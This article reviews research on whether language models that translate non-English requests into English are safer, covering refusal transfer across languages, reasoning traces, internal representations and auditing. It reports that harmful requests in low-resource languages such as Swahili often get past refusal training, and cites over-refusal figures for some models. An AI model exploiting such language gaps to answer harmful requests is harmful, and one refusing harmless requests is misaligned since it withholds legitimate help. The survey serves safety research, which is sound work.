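# Self-translation into English as the basis of a language model's safety reasoning

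## Why language models are made to work through English

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of what came before. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web. In a second stage, they train it to act as an assistant, which includes refusing to help someone build a bomb. People now use these assistants in many languages, but English dominates both stages of training.

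One response to the imbalance is to translate the user's input into English before the model reasons about it. A design that does this is called an English pivot. Some pivots use an external translator, which is a separate system. Others use self-translation, in which the model that does the reasoning also translates the input, so no second system is needed. Many current models self-translate without being prompted to.

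### How much of the training text is English

Few developers publish the language mix of their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and ran a language identifier over the results, assuming that unprompted output roughly matches the training mix. English made up 92.3% of the output of Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, all well above its 43.0% share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Russian, the archive's second language at 9.8%, made up 0.4% of Llama 3.1's output. The method is indirect, and all three models have successors, but for the older Llama 2, where Meta did publish a breakdown, the estimated ranking of languages was close to the real one.

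A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. The term is used loosely, as Nigatu and colleagues (2024) found when they analysed 150 papers on such languages for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but the papers did not agree on what kind of data or how much. The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Swahili has over 200 million speakers, according to Mugane (2022) in *Here's how Swahili has become the most spoken language in Africa*, but Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) class it as low-resource in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*. They put Telugu in the same group, and Bengali and Thai in a middle group.

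Thousands of languages have fewer resources than Swahili. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, translated sentence pairs, grammars and dictionaries that exist for each. Of these, 6,012 (73.6%) scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. The term "low-resource" therefore covers both languages that a model handles badly and languages it can hardly handle at all.

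### What refusal training does

To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, developers pair each request with two answers, a refusal marked as preferred and a harmful answer marked as rejected. Training then makes the refusals more probable and the harmful answers less probable. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes a dataset of this kind with over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. Its rejected answers came from a version of Llama with refusals disabled, because the ordinary version would refuse to write them. The model learns from these examples without being given a written rule, so if the examples are in English, it may not refuse similar requests in Swahili.

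The examples are mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly available datasets for testing or improving safety and found that 113 of them (78.5%) contain only English. Companies also hold private data, which may be more varied, but their disclosures give little evidence of this. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading chat models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in several languages for only five.

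Safety training in English does carry over to other languages to some extent. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, saw signs of this in an early ten-language test, though a clear gap remained. The experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues are better controlled, but their results are mixed. They took two Llama 3.1 models with refusals disabled and retrained them on the English pairs alone. The larger model then gave almost no harmful answers in English, but still gave them to 9.06% of harmful requests, on average, in six languages that the study treats as low-resource, such as Slovenian and Latvian. Training on all 12 languages reduced that to 0.77%. The smaller model did better with English-only training, which left 3.29%, than with the 12-language mix, which left 5.98%. Their conclusion that English alone is not enough therefore holds for one of the two models, and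 neither result covers a language with as little data as Hausa.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 1,500 papers down to 50 for their systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They found that most safety methods still come from English and depend on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. Refusals transfer poorly, and extra safety training achieves little where the underlying model barely covers the language. Researchers usually build tests by translating English ones, which can shift the meaning of a prompt and misses local harms. African languages have only a handful of safety benchmarks, one of which measures how refusals degrade in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The reviewers also cite a case from actual use in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, working in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for humans. They considered only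 studies published in English, so they may have missed local work.

### One Swahili request, step by step

A user might ask a model in Swahili, "Ninawezaje kuua mbu chumbani kwangu?" ("How can I kill the mosquitoes in my room?"). Kang and colleagues divide a model's handling of such a message into three steps.

The model first has to recover the meaning of the source text, the message in its original language. It must recognize that *kuua* is "to kill", that *mbu* are mosquitoes, and that the user wants a method. A failure at this step is a misreading, and Kang and colleagues show one in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Given a Swahili sum about oranges, it remarked on how confusing the question was, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and got the answer wrong. Misreading the mosquito question could do a different sort of damage, because without *mbu* it becomes a question about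 killing something, or someone, in a bedroom.

Next, the model judges the request and reasons about how to answer it. The request is acceptable, so the model considers what would help, such as a bed net, window screens, or an insecticide and how long to air the room afterwards. Recent models write out these steps before they answer, in a text called a reasoning trace. Finally, the model writes the answer in Swahili.

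English can come in at any of these points. At the first, an external translator or the model itself can produce a full English version, called the pivot text. Designs differ in whether the later steps still have access to the original Swahili. At the second, the trace can be in English even without a separate translation. At the third, the model can write its answer directly in Swahili, or it can draft the answer in English and then translate it, which adds another chance of error.

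Language models often come to work through English without anyone having chosen it. Kang and colleagues describe reasoning models that write their reasoning mostly in English or Chinese, whatever language the user writes in, and often begin by restating the question in the language they reason in. One explanation they cite is that training rewards correct answers, so a model drifts towards the language in which it gets the most answers right. Developers can force the model to reason in the user's language, but this often lowers its accuracy.

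### Two hopes, and what they depend on

The older reason for making models work through English is the hope that they will reason better. Takase and Honda tested this on school maths problems in 11 languages, giving each model six worked examples with solutions either in the language of the question or in English. With English solutions, Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 85.6 to 87.7 and its Swahili score from 74.4 to 79.2, still below the 95.6 it scored on the English originals. Gemma 3's average also rose, but its Swahili score fell from 84.4 to 83.6. The older Qwen2.5-32B lost almost five points in Swahili, and did better on average when it reasoned in Chinese than in English. The benefit seems to come from reasoning in a language that was plentiful in training, usually English, and it does not reliably extend to the languages where models most need to improve.

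The other hope concerns safety. If refusal training has taken hold in English, the model should judge a Swahili request translated into English as it would judge an English one. The developer then gets one standard for every language without writing thousands of examples in each. Training on safety data in each language looked like a poor alternative for a while. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on safety data translated into various languages. Harmful answers fell when the training language was high-resource, but there was little or no improvement when it was low-resource. The newer 12-language results are much better, though even Latvian has much more text available than Igbo.

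This second hope depends on the model's judgement being better in English, which it usually is. But Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on harmful requests in English and in dozens of translations, and found that not all were safer in English. Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 gave them to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. Even a perfect translation into English might therefore make a model like Llama 3.3 more likely to give a harmful answer.

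Both hopes also depend on the English version keeping the user's meaning. An external translator is built for that job, but in self-translation the work is done by the same model whose weakness in Swahili made working through English attractive. Protection may therefore fail in exactly the languages where people most need it. But a model may also be able to translate requests from a language long before it can reason or refuse reliably in that language, in which case self-translation would still help a good deal. The outcome depends on how good the translations are, how much a safety decision depends on the mistranslated words, and whether the model translates poorly from the same languages in which it reasons and refuses unreliably.

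### How researchers score translation and safety

The simplest common score for translation is ChrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET is a model trained on human ratings to predict how good a person would find the translation. People who know both languages can also score translations directly, but this is slower and costs more. Some researchers now use a language model to do the scoring. Kang and colleagues used GEMBA-DA, in which GPT-4.1 scores each translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100. Overlap scores like ChrF++ are weak for safety work because an English version of the mosquito question that lost only the mosquitoes would still share most of its characters with the reference.

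The basic measure of safety is the unsafe rate, the share of test prompts that receive a harmful answer. Many papers call it the "attack success rate" when all the prompts are harmful requests. Researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Either number can be misleading without the other, since a model that refused everything in Swahili would have an unsafe rate of zero in that language. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b answered only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Averages over languages can also be misleading. Yong and colleagues reanalysed older results in which the 2023 model Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali.

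These tests involve many thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another model judge each one. That model can also be less reliable in some languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes joint government tests led by Singapore that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The model judges' labels differed materially from those of human experts in several of the languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A judge can evidently go wrong even in a language with plenty of text, such as Japanese.

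The prompts are another source of error. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample of their prompts in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals that count against a model may have been reasonable.

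## Forms of self-translation and how to tell them apart

A model self-translates when it translates the user's message into English and then reasons about the request from its own translation. A model that judges a request in Swahili and then adds an English summary is not self-translating in this sense, because it did not base its judgement on the English text.

*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as "self-translate". Researchers already knew that models often scored higher when an external system first translated the test questions into English. But that system had learned from large collections of translated sentences that the language model never saw, so the gain might have come from the extra data. To remove the external system, Etxaniz and colleagues showed a model four example translations, had it translate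 the test question, and gave the English back to the same model as a new question. All seven models in the main comparison scored higher on average this way than on the original questions, with gains ranging from 0.3 points (the smallest model) to 3.5 (the largest). The models had no assistant training, and the tests covered subjects such as common sense and maths, so there were no refusals to measure.

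Models can also self-translate in ways other than this two-call arrangement, and these can behave quite differently when the translation is wrong. The forms differ in whether the model writes the translation down, whether the pivot text replaces or accompanies the source text in later steps, and whether the safety decision is based only on the pivot text.

### Translations that the model writes down

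When translation is a separate call, the first call returns the English and the second call receives only that English. This is a replacing pivot, meaning that later steps receive only the pivot text. If the first call turns the mosquito question into "How can I kill in my bedroom?", the second call cannot recover *mbu* from the original. Its safety decision then rests on the English alone. However, the first call receives the Swahili, and a model with assistant training might refuse to translate a request that looks alarming. A developer who counts refusals therefore needs to know which call each one came from.

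Developers can also instruct a model to think in English. The user's message stays in the model's context (the text it can consult while it writes), so this is an accompanying pivot, in which later steps see both versions. The model may never write out a full translation, because it was told only to reason in English. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) used this kind of set-up to measure how well models understand a question. They had models reason in English about a Swahili problem and about its English original. Since the reasoning language was the same both times, they attributed any drop in the score to how well the models understood the Swahili.

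Many reasoning models work in English without being told to, often starting with the restatement of the question that Kang and colleagues noticed. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) reports that two models switched to English partway through their reasoning even when the prompt was entirely in another language, so a model can do some of its thinking in the user's language first. The source text remains in view throughout, as it does when a model is told to use English.

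Finally, a developer can make the translation compulsory. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a training method that rewards a model for writing a tagged English translation before it reasons. This is again an accompanying pivot. The tags make the translation easier to find than a restatement somewhere in the first paragraphs of a long trace.

### English inside the model

A model might also work through English without writing any. The idea goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and normally only the last layer's numbers become words. A technique called the logit lens converts an earlier layer's numbers into words as though that layer were the last.

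Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one prompt, they asked for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur*. The prompt contained no English, yet the middle layers decoded to "flower" before the final layers produced the Chinese character. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language dominated in the first 40, English was the most probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese was the most probable in the last ten.

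Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English internally. Much of the information in the middle layers had no bearing on which word came next, so it could not simply be an English word to be translated later. Their tests involved single words and, apart from a first check on one other model, a single family of models.

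Later work has not settled the matter. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarizes the research since then as pointing to an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, are more doubtful. They examined the same internal states with several methods, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and got conflicting results. The logit lens found the most English. A second method, which ignores words and compares each state with the typical internal states for each language, found much less. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both methods found little English in the later layers.

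A third instrument, the tuned lens, also found little English, but this is weak evidence. The lens learns to predict the model's final output from earlier layers, and Wendler and colleagues declined to use it because this training would erase any detour through English. The amount of English also varies between models, even with the same instrument. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, used the logit lens and found that Qwen 3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two other models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. The study treats such readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

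Internal English is therefore a borderline case of self-translation. It would fit the definition if the internal state were an English version of the message, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that concepts lean towards English in models trained mostly on English.

| Form | Does the model write the translation down? | What happens to the source text? | Does the safety decision rest on the English alone? |
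|---|---|---|---|
| Separate call to the same model | Yes, in full | The English replaces it | Yes, unless the model refuses during the translation call |
| Instruction to think in English | Sometimes, often in part | The English accompanies it | Unknown without a test |
| Unprompted translation in the trace | Often, in full or in part | The English accompanies it | Unknown without a test |
| Translation that training requires | Yes, usually in a marked place | The English accompanies it | Unknown without a test |
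| English-like internal representations | No | It remains, and there is no pivot text | There is no pivot text to rest on |

Three rows end in "unknown" because an accompanying pivot makes the source text available but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The model may go back to the Swahili when it judges the request, or it may rely only on its own English. A researcher could test this by editing the English inside the trace, leaving the Swahili unchanged, and checking whether the decision changes. If the model refuses once "mosquitoes" is removed from its English, having the Swahili available did not prevent an error in the English from changing the decision.

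### Hard cases

A model that sends a Swahili message to a second copy of itself for translation is still self-translating. The copy has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do, so its Swahili is weak in the same places. The original method also used two separate runs of one model. If the developer has trained the copy further on translation, or if the message goes to a larger model from the same family, the translator's mistakes may differ from those of the model that reasons. It then makes more sense to count the translator as external, even if both models share a brand name.

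A model that quotes foreign phrases inside its English reasoning is harder to classify. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this behaviour in the s1 models, which are versions of Qwen 2.5 with extra training on English reasoning. In four languages, at least 92.5% of the sentences in their traces were purely English. Most of the rest followed a pattern called "quote-and-think", in which the model copies a phrase from the question and works out what it means. One Japanese problem says that a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white. The model quoted the phrase about the white fibre, translated it roughly into English, and tried to determine what the word for "that" referred to. It then considered how the calculation would change if the Japanese had been worded differently.

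The study takes this as a sign that the model was reasoning about the Japanese, not just translating it first. That seems right for this example, though a trace is imperfect evidence of what a model computes. Under the definition used here, the model self-translates the parts it puts into English, with the source text alongside, and the quotation shows it going back to the original. Such sentences are rare, but one can contain the phrase that a safety decision depends on.

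In the third case, the model has already decided by the time it translates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' reasoning traces at various points and made them answer at once. With no written reasoning, about a fifth of the first answers to school maths problems in English, French and Chinese were correct. Some of this may be memory of the test problems, and the effect was weaker in Swahili and nearly vanished on competition maths. But recognizing a request for a bomb recipe is probably closer in difficulty to an easy maths problem than to a competition problem, so a model may be able to do it before translating.

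If a model does decide that early, an English translation at the top of its trace may look like a pivot but is not one, because rewriting the English would not change the decision. Liu and colleagues tested only maths, so this remains a possibility for refusals. Their Swahili results suggest that it is less of a concern in low-resource languages, where the models relied more on the written trace.

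### What makes a model reason in English

Very little training is enough to make a model reason and answer in English when the question is in another language. The developers of the s1 models trained Qwen 2.5 on 1,000 reasoning traces, all in English. Before that training, Qwen 2.5 answered in the language of the question, even when the prompt included eight worked examples in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that English dominated both the reasoning and the answers after the training. The English reasoning traces had this effect without any explicit training in translation.

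Reinforcement learning can train a model to reason in English or in the language of the prompt. In a common version called GRPO, a model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better-scoring solutions more probable. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters this way on logic and maths puzzles in 11 languages. A correct answer earned a reward, which was 50% larger if the reasoning was in the desired language. That language was English in some runs and the language of the puzzle in others.

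The reward could steer models toward reasoning in either English or their training language. On questions in the one language each model had trained on, models with the English reward reasoned in English 90.7% of the time, and those with the native-language reward reasoned in the training language 94.9% of the time. On questions in other languages, the English-reward models still reasoned in English 89.7% of the time. The native-reward models were less predictable, using their training language 51.0% of the time, the language of the question 35.0% of the time and English 9.0% of the time. A model that had learned to reason in Bengali might thus handle a Korean question in Bengali, pivoting through a language that neither the user nor most auditors can read.

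English reasoning was slightly more accurate than native-language reasoning. On languages the models had trained on, its average advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 points across the five models that allowed a fair comparison. The advantage was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German. The comparison somewhat favours native-language reasoning, because Dobler and colleagues could use the native reward only where a model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time. They ran each experiment once.

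Barua and colleagues found a far wider gap. They trained a base version of Qwen 3 on 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested it on maths problems in nine other languages. It averaged 90.4 when it reasoned in English and 62.0 when it had to reason in the language of the question. On Swahili problems, the scores were 71.4 and 21.2. Extra training on maths text can widen the gap further. A version of Qwen 2.5 with such training in English and Chinese did slightly better than the ordinary version on French problems when it reasoned in English, but when it reasoned in French it scored 21.2, compared with 67.2 for the ordinary version.

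The two studies used different tests, but most of the disagreement probably comes from whether the models had been trained to reason in a language other than English. Barua and colleagues took a model that had been trained on long reasoning only in English and made it reason in another language, whereas Dobler and colleagues gave their models 500 training steps of reasoning in the other language. Another result from Barua and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained the same Qwen 3 model on 1,000 traces translated into Telugu, it scored 34.0 on a general knowledge test when reasoning in Telugu, compared with 15.5 after training on the 20,000 English traces.

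The evidence closest to safety comes from moral dilemmas rather than maths. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on the models' own correct judgements about such dilemmas, with the reasoning in the user's language. Without prompting, Qwen3-4B did under 1% of its reasoning in languages like Korean and Hindi before training, and about 90% afterwards. Its judgements also improved by 1.23 points on average, whereas forcing the untrained model to reason in the user's language had made them 2.17 points worse. Hindi was an exception, with the best results coming from the original model when its reasoning language was left unconstrained.

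The developer therefore largely determines whether a model self-translates, though perhaps not deliberately. This behavior can also change between versions, so a safety result that depends on English reasoning needs rechecking after each round of training.

### What an auditor gains from a written translation

A written translation lets an auditor who reads both languages tell a misreading from a bad judgement. Suppose a model refuses to answer the mosquito question. The refusal alone doesn't show which fault caused it. If the pivot text reads "How can I kill someone in my bedroom?", the model responded sensibly to a wrong translation, and more refusal training would not help. If the pivot text is correct, the judgement was at fault. The auditor can also replace the model's translation with a corrected one and rerun the remaining steps to see how much of the problem was due to language.

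A model can also misread a problem and still answer it correctly. Huang and colleagues gave the robe problem in Swahili to a small Qwen model that they had trained with ordinary GRPO. The model wrote in English about two cages for birds and half as much space for pet birds, yet still reached the correct answer, three. Similarly, a model in a safety test could misread a harmful request as a different harmful request and refuse it, and the test would record a success.

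How much an auditor can learn from the written text depends on whether the pivot replaces the user's words or accompanies them. With a replacing pivot, the auditor knows exactly what text the model had when it decided. With an accompanying pivot, the auditor can see what the model wrote but not how far it relied on the source text, or whether it had already decided before writing. The replacing pivot is therefore easier to audit, but it prevents the model from rechecking the user's words.

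English traces also suit some auditors better than others. A developer's English-speaking staff can follow the reasoning, although they still need a Swahili speaker to check that it addresses the right question. The user may not be able to follow any of it. Barua and colleagues point out that English reasoning makes it harder for non-English speakers to check the steps or find an error. Lee and colleagues trained their models to reason in the user's language partly for this reason.

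Without a written translation, an auditor has only the internal probes, which give conflicting estimates of how much English the model uses internally and do not produce a sentence to compare with the source. The probes also require access to the model's weights, which companies do not release for most leading models. Without the weights, an outside auditor can compare a model's answers to the same request in Swahili and in English, but cannot tell whether any difference came from the translation.

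## Whether reasoning in English makes answers in other languages safer

The safety argument for having a model translate requests into English first assumes that models refuse harmful requests more reliably in English. An early test of a similar approach, in 2023, used a one-sentence instruction to ChatGPT.

### The 2023 instruction to think in English

*All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts cover 14 types of safety problem, including insults, crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Google Translate produced draft translations, and professional translators corrected them over two rounds. The researchers tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, and all four did best in English. ChatGPT, the safest overall, gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and 37.4%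 of the Bengali ones.

They then told ChatGPT to think in English and answer in the user's language. They tested this in four languages on three of the 14 categories. The average unsafe rate fell 42%, from 16.8% to 9.7%. Russian improved most, from 13.0% to 2.7%. The rates for Chinese and French fell by about half, to 7.7% and 8.1%, but the rate for Japanese only fell from 23.7% to 20.3%.

The paper remarks that Russian also "enjoys the best translation performance from English". This is weak evidence of a link between safety and translation, because it rests on one language out of four and concerns translation out of English, whereas pivoting through English depends first on translation into it. The experiment also left out Bengali, which had the most room to improve, and counted only unsafe answers, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

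It isn't clear that ChatGPT translated anything. GPT-3.5 had no separate reasoning trace, and in the published Chinese example, the instructed model only refuses, with the same kind of apology it gave to the English version. The instruction may have made English-style refusals more likely without the model producing any intermediate English text.

The gap has since closed in some of the strongest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.00 both in English and across the test's four languages, which include English. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because a quarter of the multilingual prompts are in English, the gap between English and the other three languages is about a third larger than these figures.

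Smaller models are still clearly less safe in other languages than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Reasoning in English could narrow this gap, but the premise that models are safer in English is false for a few, such as the versions of Grok that *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found to be least safe in English.

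### Why English might help

Reasoning in English could help because translating the request makes its meaning easier for the model to interpret. It could also help because refusal training was mostly in English, so English words trigger a refusal when Swahili words with the same meaning do not. Or the language may hardly matter, and the gain may come from having the model reason about the request before it answers.

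A developer would act differently in each case. If unclear meaning is the problem, the remedy is a better translation. If the problem is that refusal training was mostly in English, even a perfect translation helps only because it puts the request in English, and more refusal examples in Swahili might work as well. If reflection makes the answers safer, the model could reflect in Swahili, and the user could then read the reasoning.

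### Recognizing harm and acting on it

*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the safety of an answer depends on more than the meaning of the request. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used harmful requests from the MultiJail test and varied the language of the request and the language of the answer separately. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 18.79% of the time when both were in a low-resource language (Bengali, Swahili or Javanese). The rate was 13.00% when only the request was in English and 2.89% when only the answer was in English.

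Giving the request in English, which amounts to a perfect translation, removed less than a third of the harmful answers. In the second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it removed almost none (28.04% against 27.10%), while answering in English brought the rate down to 4.05%. Both models are small and old, and the comparison includes only requests for which the model answered in the right language every time. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that much of the danger comes from the last step, writing the answer in a language in which the model has seldom learned to refuse.

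In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three models across 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. The researchers looked inside the models to find out whether they had failed to detect the harm or had detected it and answered anyway.

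A prompt's harmfulness can be scored from the list of numbers, *h*, that represents a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The score uses a direction *v*, which is the average of *h* over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages minus the average over harmless prompts in the same languages, scaled to length one. The score is the projection *h* · *v*, which is larger the further the state lies towards the harmful side. When *v* was removed from Qwen 2.5's internal state, the model refused almost no harmful requests in high-resource languages, which shows that the direction affects behaviour as well as predicting it.

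The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, often even when a model did not refuse. In most of the languages tested, a random harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. Adding more of *v* to the internal state restored many of the missing refusals.

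Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often register harm without acting on it. That seems right, but poor comprehension may still be part of the cause, since a half-understood request could also produce a weaker score. Some prompts got an answer even after the researchers added the direction. English might therefore help by raising a score that already indicated harm, but this experiment can't show how much of the rise would come from better understanding.

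A third experiment is closer to self-translation, because it used models that already reason mostly in English. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B harmful requests in six languages, from Chinese to Nepali. They then replaced each reasoning trace with the one the same model had written for the English version of the request, and had the model answer in the original language. If misreading had caused the harmful answers, a trace based on the English version should have prevented many of them. The average unsafe rate fell from 16.09% to 16.03% in Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% in Gemma.

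Sometimes the reasoning was safe but the answer was not. On AdvBench-X, a translated set of harmful requests, this happened in Qwen with 13.97% of Nepali prompts, 8.89% of Bengali prompts and no English prompts. Gemma's highest rate was 1.73%, in Bengali. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also estimated how much the reasoning contributed to the model's internal computation while it wrote its answer. The contribution was generally smaller outside English, and languages where it was smaller tended to have more harmful answers, though the pattern had exceptions.

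The swap shows that a model may reach a safe judgement in English and still give an unsafe answer when it switches back to the user's language. This gives developers a reason to have the model draft the whole answer in English and then translate it, despite the added risk of translation errors, or to check the finished answer. The swap does not show what would happen if Qwen had to reason in Nepali, since the original traces were also mostly English.

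### Training that draws on English refusals

If the benefit comes from English refusal training, a developer could try to extend that training to other languages, so that the model wouldn't need to translate requests into English afterwards. *English as Defense Proxy* proposes training on harmful requests in English, each preceded by an instruction to answer in another language, such as Swahili, and paired with a fixed refusal in that language. Fifty requests and ten response languages gave 500 examples. The usual method translates the request as well.

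Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared the two methods against prompting the untrained model to think and answer in English. The tests used harmful requests in the users' own languages. The table gives the percentage of these requests that received a harmful answer.

| Defence | Llama 3, all languages | Llama 3, low-resource | DeepSeek, all languages | DeepSeek, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 29.7 |
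| Prompt to think and answer in English | 3.08 | 5.40 | 9.27 | 12.38 |
| Training on translated requests and refusals | 1.05 | 2.01 | 2.16 | 4.02 |
| Training on English requests and translated refusals | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The prompt helped a good deal, which agrees with the 2023 result. But it also made the model answer in English, and the earlier comparison showed a large drop from that change alone. The result therefore cannot show that reasoning in English makes a Swahili answer safer. A user who wrote in Swahili might also be unable to read the English answer.

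They argue that English training requests work because they draw out safety knowledge the model already has. They checked the 40 most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) after each prompt for English safety words such as "Sorry". In low-resource languages like Swahili and Javanese, these words appeared about four times as often after English requests with a language instruction as after translated requests. This is suggestive, but an English request makes English words of every kind more likely, so the comparison is biased towards the hypothesis.

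Llama 3's score on multilingual exam questions fell from 47.0 before training to 44.2 after training with English requests and 25.2 after training with translated ones. The translated requests seem to have taught it to refuse nearly everything in those languages. DeepSeek showed no such difference (30.6 against 30.0). Exam questions are a weak test of over-refusal because they rarely sound dangerous, so these scores don't show whether the trained models would still answer harmless questions that do, such as how to kill mosquitoes.

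A small experiment gives some support for putting the safety reasoning in the user's language instead. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, reports a five-week project for a BlueDot course sprint in January 2026. Al Sahili started with STAR-1, about 1,000 English examples that teach a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. One model was trained on the English originals, one on translated requests with English reasoning, and one on translated requests with translated reasoning. Al Sahili tested the models in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

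On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the share of safe answers was 37.4% without training and 66.0% after English-only training. It rose to 80.5% after training with translated requests and 82.6% when the reasoning was translated too. The order was the same on a second test (57.0%, 75.4%, 83.2% and 84.2%). The model trained on fully translated examples often did better than the English-only one even on English requests.

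Most of the improvement came from translating the requests. Translating the reasoning, whose benefit Al Sahili stresses, added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. Differences this small could easily be noise, since the study used a single base model of 1.5 billion parameters, five languages and an automated judge. The results in Hindi also did not always follow the pattern. The translated sets contained the same material in several forms, which may have worked as extra training data.

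The base model's developers had trained it to reason in the user's language, so English reasoning examples did not match its earlier training. Even so, the setting with translated requests and English reasoning came within about two points of the best result, which is decent evidence that a model can learn safe behaviour in Thai from reasoning written in English. Together with *English as Defense Proxy*, this result suggests that English is a usable source of refusals, but it gives no reason to think that the model must keep reasoning in English after training.

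### Whether reflection helps by itself

A model that translates a request into English before answering also spends longer on it. If extra reasoning made models safer in any language, translating into English would appear to improve safety even if English itself made no difference.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) give reasons to doubt that extra reasoning makes models much safer. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only its internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Across four reasoning models, balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. Once a model had written the first fifth of its trace, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision.

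They also compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 became more willing to answer both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both.

These results make it more likely that a translation inside a reasoning trace comes too late to change the decision. Replacing the original prompt with an English translation avoids this problem, because the second call receives only English. However, Ri and colleagues did not compare languages, and a model's decision may be less fixed when it has only partly interpreted the request.

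Other comparisons of the same models with reasoning on and off have had conflicting results. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave 2,000 harmful requests to three Qwen 3 models and found that reasoning made all of them less safe. The largest model's share of harmful answers rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen 3 models safer but made the smallest and largest ones riskier. The two papers used different prompts and measures, and neither supports a general rule that more reasoning makes answers safer.

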